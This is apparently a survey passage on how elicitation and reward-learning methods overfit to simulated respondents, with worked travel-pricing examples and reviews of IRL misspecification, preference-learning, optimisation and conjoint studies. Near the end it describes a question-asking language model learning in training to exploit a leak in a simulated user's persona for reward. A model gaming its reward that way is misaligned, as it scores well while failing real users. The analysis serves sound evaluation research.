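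A gap between the columns may mean that the models memorized the dataset, or only that they have general knowledge of films, which would also help them serve real people. A third set of targets, real films of similar fame that are not in the dataset, would help separate the two. If scores are as high on these films as on the original targets, general knowledge is the more likely explanation. The test also suits only recommenders that read item descriptions. KBRD and UniCRS rely on a database of facts about real films, so they would do badly on invented ones even if nothing had leaked.

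The traveller makes a cleaner test because her value for a trip depends only on price and hours. Researchers could give the airlines and cities invented names and leave every price and duration unchanged. A method that learns w only from her choices should estimate it as accurately as before. If a method's error grows, it was also relying on its associations with the real names.

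## How an elicitation method overfits to the assumed way of answering

Every elicitation method assumes a response model, even if it only assumes that all answers are correct. Misspecification is a mismatch between that model and how the respondent actually answers. A method overfits to the simulator when its assumptions, settings or training match the simulated user in a way that improves its benchmark score but not its results with people. The score then doesn't show how much misspecification would hurt the method outside the benchmark, where its response model is wrong.

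An elicitation method can match the simulated user's way of answering because the same formula is used to generate the answers and to fit them, because the developer tuned the settings on one kind of respondent, or because the method chooses questions by a rule that is optimal only for that kind of respondent. All three can apply to a question-asking model trained on simulated users.

### One formula on both sides

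Greco and colleagues' method for ranking if-then rules that explain a classifier's decisions is a clear example of a shared formula. The user ranks a few rules, and the method looks for weights that reproduce the ranking. A rule's score is a weighted sum of the features it mentions, its support (the share of cases it covers) and its confirmation (the strength of its evidence for the decision), minus a penalty for length. No weight can be negative.

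The simulated user follows the same formula without errors, so at least one set of weights, her own, reproduces her ranking. A real user may have no such weights. Someone who values a mention of cell shape only when the rule leaves out cell size has no single weight for shape. Someone who distrusts a measurement and wants rules without it would need a negative weight.

In a worked example on breast cancer data, the simulated user ranks ten of fifteen rules. The method gives confirmation a weight of 0.180, when the true weight is 0.003, and gives support no weight, when the true weight is 0.114. It still finds the right top five rules. Its full ranking differs from the true one only by three swaps of adjacent rules, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94, not the 0.41 that the paper reports. Greco and colleagues consider the wrong weights harmless because support and confirmation tend to rise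 and fall together. That is reasonable for a user whose preferences are a weighted sum, but they leave tests with people to future work.

The shared assumptions may also affect which version of the method looks better. One version picks the weights that separate the ranked rules most clearly. The other averages 10,000 sets of weights, spread evenly over all those that fit the ranking, and recovers the simulated preferences slightly better. The simulated users' weights are drawn without favouring any criterion, which particularly suits an even average, so the second version might lose its advantage with people.

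### Five questions and one slip

The effect of a wrong response model is easier to follow with a single unknown. Suppose that an hour is worth 2 euros to a traveller, and that the method starts from a range of 0 to 32 euros. Each question offers a faster trip that saves one hour, so the extra price is the break-even value of an hour. Bisection, which halves the range with each question, asks about 16, 8, 4 and 2 euros, and then about 1 or 3. If all the answers are correct, the final range is 1 euro wide and its midpoint is 0.50 euros from her true value.

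Two travellers with the same w can make mistakes in different ways. One gives the wrong answer to 10% of questions, however easy they are, like B-Pref's Mistake teacher. The other is Boltzmann-rational with β = ln 3 per euro, so her odds of answering correctly triple with every euro of difference in value between the options.

| Extra price of the fast trip | Gap in value | Error rate, slipping traveller | Error rate, Boltzmann traveller |
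|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | €14 | 10% | 0.00002% |
| €8 | €6 | 10% | 0.14% |
| €4 | €2 | 10% | 10% |
| €2 | €0 | Either answer is right | Either answer is right |
| €1 or €3 | €1 | 10% | 25% |

The two travellers make similar numbers of mistakes, on average 0.43 per run for the slipping traveller and 0.33 for the Boltzmann traveller. But bisection's estimate of w is off by an average of 2.91 euros with the slipping traveller and 0.94 euros with the Boltzmann traveller.

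Most of the difference comes from the first question, where bisection can't recover from a mistake. The slipping traveller answers it wrongly in one run out of ten, and the method then reports at least 16.5. The Boltzmann traveller makes this mistake about twice in ten million runs, so a benchmark that uses only her would almost never reveal the weakness.

### What it costs to allow for slips

One fix is to repeat each question until one answer leads by two. With a 10% slip rate, each answer changes the odds by a factor of nine, so a lead of two means odds of 81 to 1. For the slipping traveller, this reduces the average error from 2.91 to 0.78 euros, but it takes about 14 questions instead of five.

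With the Boltzmann traveller, the repair also takes about 14 questions, and the miss falls only from 0.94 to 0.62 euros. A developer who tested only on her might reasonably decide that this improvement of 0.32 euros isn't worth nine more questions.

A better method avoids repeating a question. It keeps a probability for every value of w, and after each answer it multiplies that probability by 0.9 if the value agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't. It then asks about the price that splits the total probability in half. After a mistaken first answer, the values below 16 still have 10% of the probability. Each correct answer then multiplies this share by 1.8, so three correct answers raise it to 18%, 32% and then 58%. Because the share is now more than half, the method asks about a price below 16 again.

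Allowing for wrong answers also has a drawback, because it takes more questions. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits of information, while a perfect answer can carry one bit. Finding the right 1-euro band out of 32 takes five bits, so any method needs at least about 9.4 questions on average to find it with near certainty. If the traveller never makes a mistake, five questions are enough and the extra ones are unnecessary.

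### Settings and questions that suit one respondent

Tuning can make a method worse for people even if it improves the benchmark score. Suppose a developer has room for two extra questions, enough to ask one of the five questions three times and take the majority answer. Repeating the question about 4 euros helps the Boltzmann traveller most, lowering her average miss from 0.94 to 0.81, but it leaves the slipping traveller's at 2.78. Repeating the question about 16 euros instead would have cut the slipping traveller's miss to 1.87, with no measurable effect on the Boltzmann traveller's.

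Greco and colleagues chose the length of their users' rankings in a similar way. Scores improved until the simulated user had ranked about 12 to 14 rules, and Greco and colleagues recommend 7 to 12 as a compromise between accuracy and effort. But the simulated user never makes mistakes. If a person sometimes puts two similar rules in the wrong order, each additional rule makes it more likely that no weights can reproduce the ranking. The best length for people could therefore be different, especially if the method requires an exact fit.

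A rule for choosing questions can exploit the response model even more directly. Suppose the method can offer trips that save ten hours instead of one, at ten times the price. The break-even values of an hour stay the same, but every gap in value is ten times as large. The Boltzmann traveller then answers almost perfectly, and her average miss falls to 0.50 euros. A method that chooses questions by their expected information under the Boltzmann rule would therefore choose these trips. But the larger gaps don't make the slipping traveller's answers more accurate, and a real traveller may value the tenth hour differently from the first.

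### When small errors do large damage

The main theoretical results on misspecification come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. The response model predicts how likely each action is, given the reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the real and assumed probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The learner picks the reward under which the observed actions are most likely.

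Hong and colleagues' negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any recorded data and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator within that limit for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. They construct this demonstrator by starting from the assumed model and, for one reward far from the inferred one, adding probability in tiny windows around the recorded actions. The windows are so narrow that the divergence hardly changes, but the recorded actions become the most likely ones under that reward.

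Hong and colleagues point out that this construction is adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two trips, because neither answer can be split into narrow windows. It would be more relevant to a method that asks the traveller for an exact price.

Their positive result says that, on average over datasets,

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × KL divergence.

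Here the divergence is an average over the situations the demonstrator visits, calculated at the true reward. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change. The theorem requires c to be above zero for both the real and the assumed behaviour. The estimated reward fits the data best, and the true reward fits worse by at most the divergence. If the fit worsens quickly with distance from the estimate, the true reward must be close to the estimate.

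The bound is linear in the divergence, but a small c can make it useless. For the Boltzmann traveller and the question about 16 euros, c is about 0.00000003 over the range from 0 to 32, because her answer hardly depends on w when the gap is large. A divergence of 0.01 would then allow an error of over 800 euros. If no gap could exceed 2 euros, c would be 0.11 and the same divergence would allow an error of at most 0.43 euros. The slipping traveller doesn't meet the condition, which requires a curve, because her chance of choosing the fast trip is the same for every w below the break-even point.

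Hong and colleagues found experimentally that more accurate models of the demonstrator gave more accurate inferred rewards. In one test, ten people played Lunar Lander, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward parameter. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings, then moved the learner's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The reward error fell as the assumed model got closer to the imitation. This test is more informative than one with an invented bias because the errors came from people, but the demonstrator was still one program that blended ten players.

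### Which errors leave the best choice intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and work out which errors in the response model still lead to a usable reward. One standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for acting in every situation. A stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

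A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no misspecification under either standard. One that assumes Boltzmann behaviour still finds the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, but it gets the whole ranking right only if its sole mistake is the value of β. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much the demonstrator discounts the future or what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate note, however, that this result requires an exact match and that small errors may do little harm.

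The slipping traveller shows how the two standards differ. She picks the better trip 90% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner that treats each question separately identifies the better trip in every pair. But with β = ln 3, a 10% error rate always implies a gap of 2 euros between the trips. The learner would therefore infer that mistakes on the questions about 16, 8 and 4 euros each cost her 2 euros, when they really cost 14, 6 and 2.

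An elicitation method usually assumes that one w explains all the answers, which makes the problem worse. If it repeatedly asked only about 16 euros, it would infer that w is 14, since this makes the gap 2 euros. If it asked equally often about 16 and 8 euros, its estimate would be 6.7, and adding as many questions about 4 euros would reduce it to 3.2. More answers to the same questions wouldn't bring any of these estimates to the true value of 2. Skalse and Abate extend their results to restricted families of rewards, but their guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires behaviour that the assumed model could have produced, and no single w can produce a 10% error rate on all three questions.

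### Biases and habits

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares the harm from a bias with the harm from modelling it wrongly. The researchers simulated demonstrators, partly because experimenters can't assign a bias to a person. These demonstrators were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. In small random tasks with 64 possible rewards, the researchers calculated how much probability a learner gave to the true reward.

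Learners that knew the bias often did better with biased demonstrators than with perfectly rational ones. Every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion improved the inference at some setting. In a driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead acted much the same whatever she wanted, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed, which revealed her preference.

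When the learner instead assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences became much worse. The resulting loss was far greater than the differences between the biases, and the learner could do better by ignoring the behaviour than by learning from it. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues therefore see value in approximate models of human bias, but all their demonstrators were simulated.

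In a benchmark, a simulated user's mistakes can therefore provide information about its preferences. When the fast trip costs 4 euros more, a Boltzmann traveller chooses it 4% of the time if w is 1, 10% if w is 2 and 25% if w is 3. A method can learn w from these frequencies, whereas a perfect traveller would choose the slow trip every time in all three cases. If people's mistakes don't follow the same formula, the method loses this information and may infer the wrong value of w from their error rates.

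Errors can also persist from one answer to the next. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) criticise the Boltzmann rule for treating each error as independent. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the reward is fixed and known, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, favouring those with higher expected reward, and update the probabilities after every action, so four days of route A make a fifth much more likely.

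Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann model and their own model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing, while their model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other human games. This is strong evidence that the players' errors in this game were systematic, but the reward was known, and they leave inferring unknown rewards to future work.

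If the reward is unknown, a Boltzmann learner could interpret the walker's habit as a preference for route A. Skalse and Abate's guarantee wouldn't apply, because the best route isn't the one she takes most often. A model of habits wouldn't necessarily distinguish habit from preference either, since a person who prefers the scenery on route A would behave the same way.

Persistent errors also undermine the repair for bisection, which is to repeat a question. If a traveller who misreads the offer of 16 euros gives the same answer when asked again, two matching answers are wrong 10% of the time, rather than the 1.2% expected with independent errors. When she does misread it, the method uses an extra question and then assigns odds of 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

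### Adaptive questions

None of these results directly covers adaptive elicitation, where a method chooses its next question based on earlier answers. There, a wrong response model affects which questions the method asks as well as how it interprets the answers. Hong and colleagues take the demonstrations as given and assume that they identify a unique reward. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, while an elicitation method may have only five or twenty answers. Chan and colleagues use demonstrations of up to 30 steps in their random tasks, and many of their biases concern planning over time, which a single choice between two trips barely involves.

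Adaptive questions can make the damage worse, as they do after a slip in bisection, but they can also limit it. Suppose a method assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = ln 3, and the slipping traveller mistakenly chooses the fast trip at 16 euros. Under that rule, her answer is about 480,000 times as likely if w is 14 as if it is 2. If the method kept asking about 16 euros, it would need 125 correct answers to make 2 as plausible as 14 again. At 8 euros, two correct answers would be enough, because travellers with these two values of w would almost always choose differently there. A rule that asks near its current estimate would start above 16 and reach 8 only gradually, so how well a method recovers depends on its choice of questions as well as its response model.

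## Experiments in which a different respondent changed the result

A benchmark with a wrong response model can still identify the best method if the error hurts every method about equally. Researchers in reinforcement learning, optimisation and marketing have tested this by running the same methods with more than one kind of respondent, although only some of these experiments included human respondents.

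### Human and scripted labels for the same models

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared three models that learn a reward from choices between three-second clips of a simulated robot. All three use the Boltzmann rule to turn the values of two clips into the probability of each choice, but they calculate a clip's value differently:

- The Markovian model (MR) gives each time step a reward that depends only on the robot's current state and action, then adds up the rewards.
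- The non-Markovian model (NMR) lets each reward also depend on what happened earlier in the clip, then adds them up.
- Preference Transformer (PT), the proposed method, uses the history too, but multiplies each reward by a weight calculated from the whole clip. A single fall can therefore count for more than many steady steps.

Each model was trained twice, once on human labels and once on labels from a perfect oracle that chose the clip with the higher total task reward. A standard algorithm then trained a robot on each learned reward, using only recorded behaviour. The scores measure how well the trained robot did on the benchmark's task. For the maze and locomotion tasks, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance, while the robot-arm scores are success rates. Each figure is an average over four tasks, with eight runs per task.

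| Tasks | Labels | MR | NMR | PT | Robot trained on the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

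On the robot-arm tasks, human labels lowered all three scores by three to five points and left their order unchanged. The order also held in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, but PT's lead over NMR grew from 11 points to 25. Most of NMR's drop came from one maze dataset, where its score fell from 67 to 20.

PT's average score on AntMaze stayed nearly constant when humans labeled the clips, but its scores on the two large-maze datasets changed substantially. With human labels, its score rose from 23 to 42 on one and fell from 45 to 20 on the other.

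The order changed only in locomotion, where NMR was best with scripted labels and PT was best with human labels. This reversal depends on a single hopping task, in which PT was 47 points behind NMR with scripted labels and 30 points ahead with human labels. Without that task, PT would have led by about 94 to 85 with scripted labels and 89 to 82 with human labels.

Results on the hopping task varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 29 to 38 points. The 77-point swing is still about three times its standard error, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain all of it. But the eight runs repeated only the training, using the same 100 human labels or the same scripted ones, so it is unclear whether another 100 human labels would have produced the same reversal.

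### Different criteria or more mistakes

Kim and colleagues provided the human labels themselves, following written instructions for each task. In AntMaze, the first priority was to reach the goal quickly without wandering or falling. A robot that had flipped over or was heading the wrong way ranked lower even if it was closer to the goal. For the walking robot, a clip ranked lower if the robot was about to fall, slipped or used only one leg, even if it had travelled further. Distance mattered only when two clips were otherwise about equal.

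The scripted respondent had no such priorities. In one example, it preferred an overturned robot because that robot was nearer the goal, while the human labeller preferred the one still standing. The scripted choice was correct by the formula, so the disagreement did not come from a human mistake. Kim and colleagues report high rates of disagreement on every task and conclude that tests with scripted respondents can mislead.

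It is less clear what the scripted respondent measured in AntMaze. Kim and colleagues describe the task reward as zero except near the goal, which would make most pairs of clips a tie. A respondent that prefers the clip in which the robot is nearer the goal must use some measure of distance, so the labels may have come from a different version of the reward.

The different criteria also make the scores harder to interpret, because in locomotion the function that generated the scripted labels also scored the trained robots. A robot trained on human labels might learn to land more steadily but lose points for moving more slowly. But this can't explain all the losses. On another hopping task, MR's score fell from 63 to 12, close to random behaviour, so it had evidently failed to learn to hop well by any reasonable standard. PT's score on the same task fell only from 94 to 85.

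PT may have coped better with human labels because people judged by different criteria from the script, since its weights let it emphasise a fall or a wrong turn. But people's mistakes could also have widened the gap if MR and NMR were more sensitive to them than PT. To separate these explanations, researchers could reverse a random share of the scripted labels, matching the rate at which people disagreed with the script. If MR and NMR then did as badly as they did with human labels, random errors would be enough to explain the result. The only scripted respondent that Kim and colleagues tested made no errors.

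The choice of labellers also limits what the result shows. Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves because they knew the tasks well and expected crowd workers' labels to be noisy. But they had also designed PT to detect critical events, and their labelling instructions gave priority to such events. People who didn't know the method might have judged mostly by distance, which would have made their labels more like the script's. In AntMaze, Kim and colleagues also compared anonymised pairs of trained robots and preferred those trained with PT. This avoids the problem with the task reward, but the judges had again written the criteria themselves.

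They then used 300 human labels to teach a hopping robot to do double backflips, which a robot trained with MR failed to learn. A scripted benchmark can't easily include this task because a reward function for a good double backflip is hard to write. Tasks like this are the main reason to learn from preferences, so scripted benchmarks tend to leave out the cases where the method would be most useful.

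### Regret instead of total reward

People and scripts disagree in simple grid worlds as well as on complicated robots. Kim and colleagues note that Knox and colleagues observed this in 2022 and proposed that preferences depend on each clip's regret instead of its total reward. A clip's regret is how much worse it leaves the robot than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point would have.

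Suppose a robot is ten steps from the exit of a maze and gets a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the exit, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so a respondent who adds up rewards is indifferent. After the first clip the robot needs seven more steps, for a total of ten, so the regret is 0. After the second it needs thirteen more, for a total of sixteen, so the regret is 6. A Boltzmann-rational respondent with β = 1 who judges by regret would choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

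A method that assumes people add up rewards would explain this near-certain preference by inferring a higher reward for steps towards the exit than for steps away from it, although the true reward is −1 for both. The robot might still find the exit in this maze, but the inferred reward could be misleading if someone moved the exit, because the same steps might then lead away from it.

Here the respondent makes almost no errors but answers a different question from the one the method assumes, so raising or lowering β would not correct the mismatch. The regret model is also limited, because judging regret requires some idea of the best behaviour from each position, which a person may not have for an unfamiliar robot. Kim and colleagues point out that Knox and colleagues' method relies on several assumptions and suggest combining it with their own.

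Researchers could also change the respondents rather than the model, by training labellers to add up distance and subtract effort, as the scripted respondent does. This would presumably increase agreement. In the AntMaze example, however, labellers would then have to prefer the overturned robot. Their answers would fit the method's assumptions better but would no longer show that people dislike robots falling over.

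In Tung and colleagues' 2026 route-planning study, CRED beat random routes on the delivery task only with human participants. This was probably because people found the random routes hard to read, rather than because the criterion differed.

### Simulated decision makers in optimisation

In optimisation with several conflicting objectives, researchers have mostly replaced one simulated respondent with a more realistic one. The methods they test are often evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations. An interactive algorithm stops at intervals to ask a decision maker which solutions she prefers, then uses her answers to focus its search.

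López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2015), in *Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO*, proposed testing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization (EMO) algorithms on "machine decision makers" with biases and inconsistencies described in earlier research. They tested only one algorithm, so their experiment can show whether these faults hurt its performance but not whether they would change how several algorithms rank.

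Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021), in *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Algorithms*, gave a machine decision maker an S-shaped utility function based on models from behavioural economics. Earlier studies had used simpler functions. They tested two leading interactive algorithms on standard problems with two or three objectives, and neither consistently found the solutions with the highest utility.

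An S-shaped utility is hard for a method that expects every improvement to be worth the same. Suppose the traveller's value for a trip of h hours, before subtracting its price, is

100 / (1 + exp(h − 6)) euros.

Cutting a trip from nine hours to eight is worth about 7 euros to her, and cutting it from seven hours to six is worth about 23 euros. A method that assumes a single w would estimate it at 7 or 23, depending on which trips the questions covered. Even if she answered every question perfectly, no single w would be correct.

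Both algorithms had trouble in the 2021 experiment, which shows that good results with a simple function are not enough to call an interactive algorithm reliable. The result doesn't show that the simpler functions had ranked the wrong algorithm first. The experiment also used no people, so its realism depends on the behavioural models behind the function it used.

### A decision maker without a fixed target

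In *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker*, Afsar, Ruiz and Miettinen (2021) tried to imitate how people learn about a problem. Their artificial decision maker, ADM-II, has no utility function. It pools the solutions from all the algorithms under test, removes any solution that another one beats, and divides the rest into sectors by how they balance the objectives.

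ADM-II then works in two phases. In the learning phase, it steers the search towards the non-empty sector with the fewest solutions. In the decision phase, it selects the sector that had the most solutions when the learning phase ended and looks for better ones there. It can express its preferences as target values, preferred ranges, selected or rejected solutions, or choices between two solutions.

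ADM-II can give opposite answers about the same pair of solutions in its learning and decision phases. In the learning phase, it picks the solution closer in direction to the least explored sector, and in the decision phase, it picks the one closer to an ideal point that combines the best value found for each objective. A method that assumed one fixed utility function would have to treat this change as an error, although ADM-II is following its rules.

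Afsar and colleagues used ADM-II to compare two algorithms, iRVEA and iNSGAIII, on four standard problems with three to nine objectives, running each comparison 21 times. They measured how close the solutions came to the region ADM-II specified and how well they covered it. The better algorithm depended on the problem and the number of objectives. On DTLZ3, iNSGAIII had the lower error in the decision phase with four objectives (0.079, against 0.185 for iRVEA), but iRVEA had the lower error with nine (0.327, against 0.960 for iNSGAIII).

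The phase had much less effect on the ranking of the algorithms. In all twelve cases (four problems, each with four, seven and nine objectives), the algorithm with the lower error in the learning phase also had the lower error in the decision phase, even though the respondent's aim had changed from exploring to refining. However, some of the differences were tiny, and both phases used the same error-free decision maker.

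Both algorithms in the comparison ran for the same number of generations, but iNSGAIII evaluated more candidate solutions, in one case nearly twice as many. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra evaluations.

A more basic problem is that ADM-II's preferences depend on which algorithms take part. If a third algorithm filled a different sector with solutions, ADM-II could choose that sector for the decision phase, and the ranking of the first two might change. A real decision maker also learns from the solutions she sees, but she usually has some reason to want one kind of solution besides how many of them the algorithms found. Afsar and colleagues acknowledge that ADM-II doesn't cover all human biases. They recommend it for finding promising methods, which researchers can then test with people or apply directly to a problem. The experiments support using ADM-II to choose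 methods for testing with people much better than using it to choose methods to apply directly.

### Accuracy and variety among simulated buyers

Simulations in marketing have tested more systematically which properties of respondents change the ranking of methods. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, simulated four types of buyer by combining high or low accuracy with high or low variety. The experiment used ten sets of 100 buyers for each type, and each buyer answered eight questions by choosing among products with four features at four levels each.

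The buyers' choices followed the Boltzmann rule. To raise accuracy, the researchers tripled the average size of the preference weights while keeping the noise the same, which has the same effect as a larger β. They controlled variety by changing how much the weights differed between buyers.

The table compares four ways of choosing questions. Fixed questions balance the product features evenly. Tailored questions suit the average buyer, based on a pretest. Adaptive questions use each buyer's earlier answers to narrow the range of possible weights, as in Toubia and colleagues' earlier work. The last column adds an allowance for wrong answers to the adaptive method. The numbers are errors in the estimated weights, so lower is better, and an error of 0.5 is half the size of an average weight.

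| Simulated buyers | Fixed | Tailored | Adaptive | Adaptive, allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and varied | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| Inaccurate and similar | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.612 |
| Accurate and varied | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.487 |
| Accurate and similar | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.438 |

The adaptive questions beat the tailored ones when buyers varied and lost when buyers were similar, regardless of how accurate the buyers' answers were. This makes sense because questions designed for the average buyer suit nearly everyone when buyers are much alike. Accuracy did affect the comparison with fixed questions among similar buyers, where the adaptive questions did worse when answers were inaccurate and slightly better when they were accurate.

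Allowing for errors improved the adaptive questions, but among similar buyers they still did no better than the tailored ones. A version that also started from a rough estimate of how weights varied in the population was best, or not significantly different from the best, for all four types. The adaptive method's main handicap with similar buyers therefore seems to have been its lack of information about the population, not its failure to allow for errors. The simulations probably overstated how well the improved version would perform, because they gave it, like the tailored questions, more accurate information about the population than a real pretest would.

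The allowance for errors also helped in a modest test where its assumption about errors was wrong. It assumes that buyers pick their favourite product with a fixed probability and otherwise choose among the rest with equal probability, but the simulated buyers erred more often when the choice was close. Adding the allowance still significantly improved the adaptive questions in nine of sixteen combinations of buyer type and estimation method.

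### When the label or the analysis changes

Toubia and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the adaptive questions in their 2004 simulations had improved estimates only when response error was low. In the table, however, the adaptive questions also beat the tailored questions for inaccurate, varied buyers. One possible reason is that "inaccurate" meant something different in the two studies. The average size of the weights for inaccurate buyers was 0.5 in 2004 and 1 in 2007, so the newer buyers' choices were more consistent with their preferences.

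Toubia and colleagues chose a value of 3 for the high-accuracy setting after looking at a commercial study of software that covered about 1,200 home customers and more than 600 business customers. They also checked their variety settings against the variation estimated in that study. Most scripted respondents have less support from human data, but a researcher starting a new survey still wouldn't know which row of the table applied to her buyers.

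The order also depended on how the researchers analysed the answers. The errors in the table come from hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that uses everyone's answers to improve the estimate for each person. When Toubia, Hauser and Garcia estimated each buyer's weights from her answers alone, the adaptive questions beat the tailored ones for all four types. For accurate, similar buyers, the errors were 0.702 for the adaptive questions and 1.057 for the tailored ones, compared with 0.441 and 0.404 in the table. Hierarchical Bayes is the more relevant analysis because it was more accurate for every type, but a benchmark that used only the simpler analysis would not have shown the reversal.

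The answer format can matter too. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia and colleagues simulated buyers who compared two products and rated how strongly they preferred one. When the number of questions was small, adaptive questions were best or tied for best at every tested level of accuracy in the buyers' answers and variety in their preferences. Ratings give more information than choices, so this consistency doesn't carry over to a method that asks the traveller only which trip she prefers.

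### Tests with real buyers

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia followed their simulations with a field experiment on 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each person answered two sets of ten questions chosen by different methods, and each set ended with two random questions to test predictions. Later, participants ranked six cases of wine for a lottery in which one in 200 would win a case worth 100 dollars. The Australians ranked the cases hypothetically because the law did not allow them to win alcohol.

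Toubia, Hauser and Garcia describe the results for the new methods as promising, but they did not design the study to check the reversal in the simulations. Half of the comparison tested fixed questions against the original adaptive ones, and the other half tested tailored questions against adaptive ones that allowed for errors. No participant therefore answered both tailored and original adaptive questions, the two kinds whose ranking had reversed. Comparing those two kinds would mean comparing different people, which is a less sensitive test.

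In *Form + Function*, Kang, Ren and colleagues (2019) tested a method that asks about car designs. It alternates between asking which shape a person likes better and asking which car she would buy once she sees the price and fuel economy. The method estimated individual preferences better than conventional conjoint analysis, both in simulations and in an online study. This is evidence that a new method's advantage in simulation can also hold with people, but the comparison was between one proposed method and a conventional alternative, not among several close competitors.

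In a pilot test by Kang and colleagues, some participants behaved in a way the simulations had not included, repeatedly answering "no choice" to get through the survey quickly. The researchers therefore removed the option. B-Pref's scripted respondent skips a pair only when both options are poor, but a person who skips to finish early may reveal nothing about her preferences. A method that treats her skips as a dislike of both cars would misjudge what she wants.

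## Question-asking models trained on simulated users

Some developers now train language models to ask questions by rewarding them for how their conversations with simulated users turn out. A language model has billions of parameters, so it can fit a simulated user much more closely than an elicitation method with a few settings can. Training reinforces whatever is rewarded with that particular simulated user, so a flaw in the simulation that would have shifted a benchmark score only slightly can become the main thing the model learns.

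Suppose the traveller's persona prompt contains w = 26 and she states the number when asked. A model has four practice conversations with her. In three, it offers pairs of trips and receives a reward of 0.6 for a rough estimate. In the fourth, it happens to ask for the number and receives 1. In a benchmark, this leak would raise the average score from 0.6 to 0.7. In training, a common algorithm compares each conversation's reward with the group's average, so the fourth gets a value of +0.3 and the others get −0.1 each. The update makes the direct question more likely and the pairs of trips less likely. After enough updates, the model may ask every simulated traveller for the number and score close to 1, but it will have unlearned the questions a real traveller could answer.

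### The training loop

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that turns a short request into a detailed description for an image generator. Their loop has five steps:

1. **Sample a user.** They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details, and have a language model write a short request from the rest.
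2. **Ask.** The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request and asks one question for each hidden detail.
3. **Answer.** Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite plays the user. It has the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
4. **Score.** The assistant writes its final description, and the same Gemini model, now acting as a judge, checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered.
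5. **Update.** The assistant holds 32 conversations about each request. The algorithm subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, then makes everything the assistant wrote in the better conversations more likely and everything in the worse ones less likely.

Subtracting the average mostly removes credit for details that the assistant could have guessed from the request, because a good guess raises all 32 rewards alike. It doesn't remove credit for exploiting the simulated user, since the assistant does so in only a few conversations at first.

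Some designers restrict the simulated user's answers so that the question-asking model has less to exploit. The simulated user in *Sherlock Your Queries* (2025) can reply only "Yes", "No" or "I can't answer". The one in *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) answers from prepared material and is non-committal about everything else. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) discards practice conversations in which the simulated user breaks its instructions. But a model that has practised only on yes-or-no answers is unprepared for replies like "it depends on whether I have the kids with me".

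### STaR-GATE

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) is an early version of the loop. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas and, for each one, ideal answers to everyday requests, such as a request for a good book. This produced 25,500 combinations of persona, request and answer. For each training combination, Mistral-7B held ten conversations with Mixtral-8x7B, which played the persona, and asked up to three questions in each. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on the conversation, of each ten, that made the ideal answer most probable.

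After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. The win rate was 65% with Mistral-7B playing the user and peaked at 62% with Gemma-7B. All of these tests used simulated users and a GPT-4 judge.

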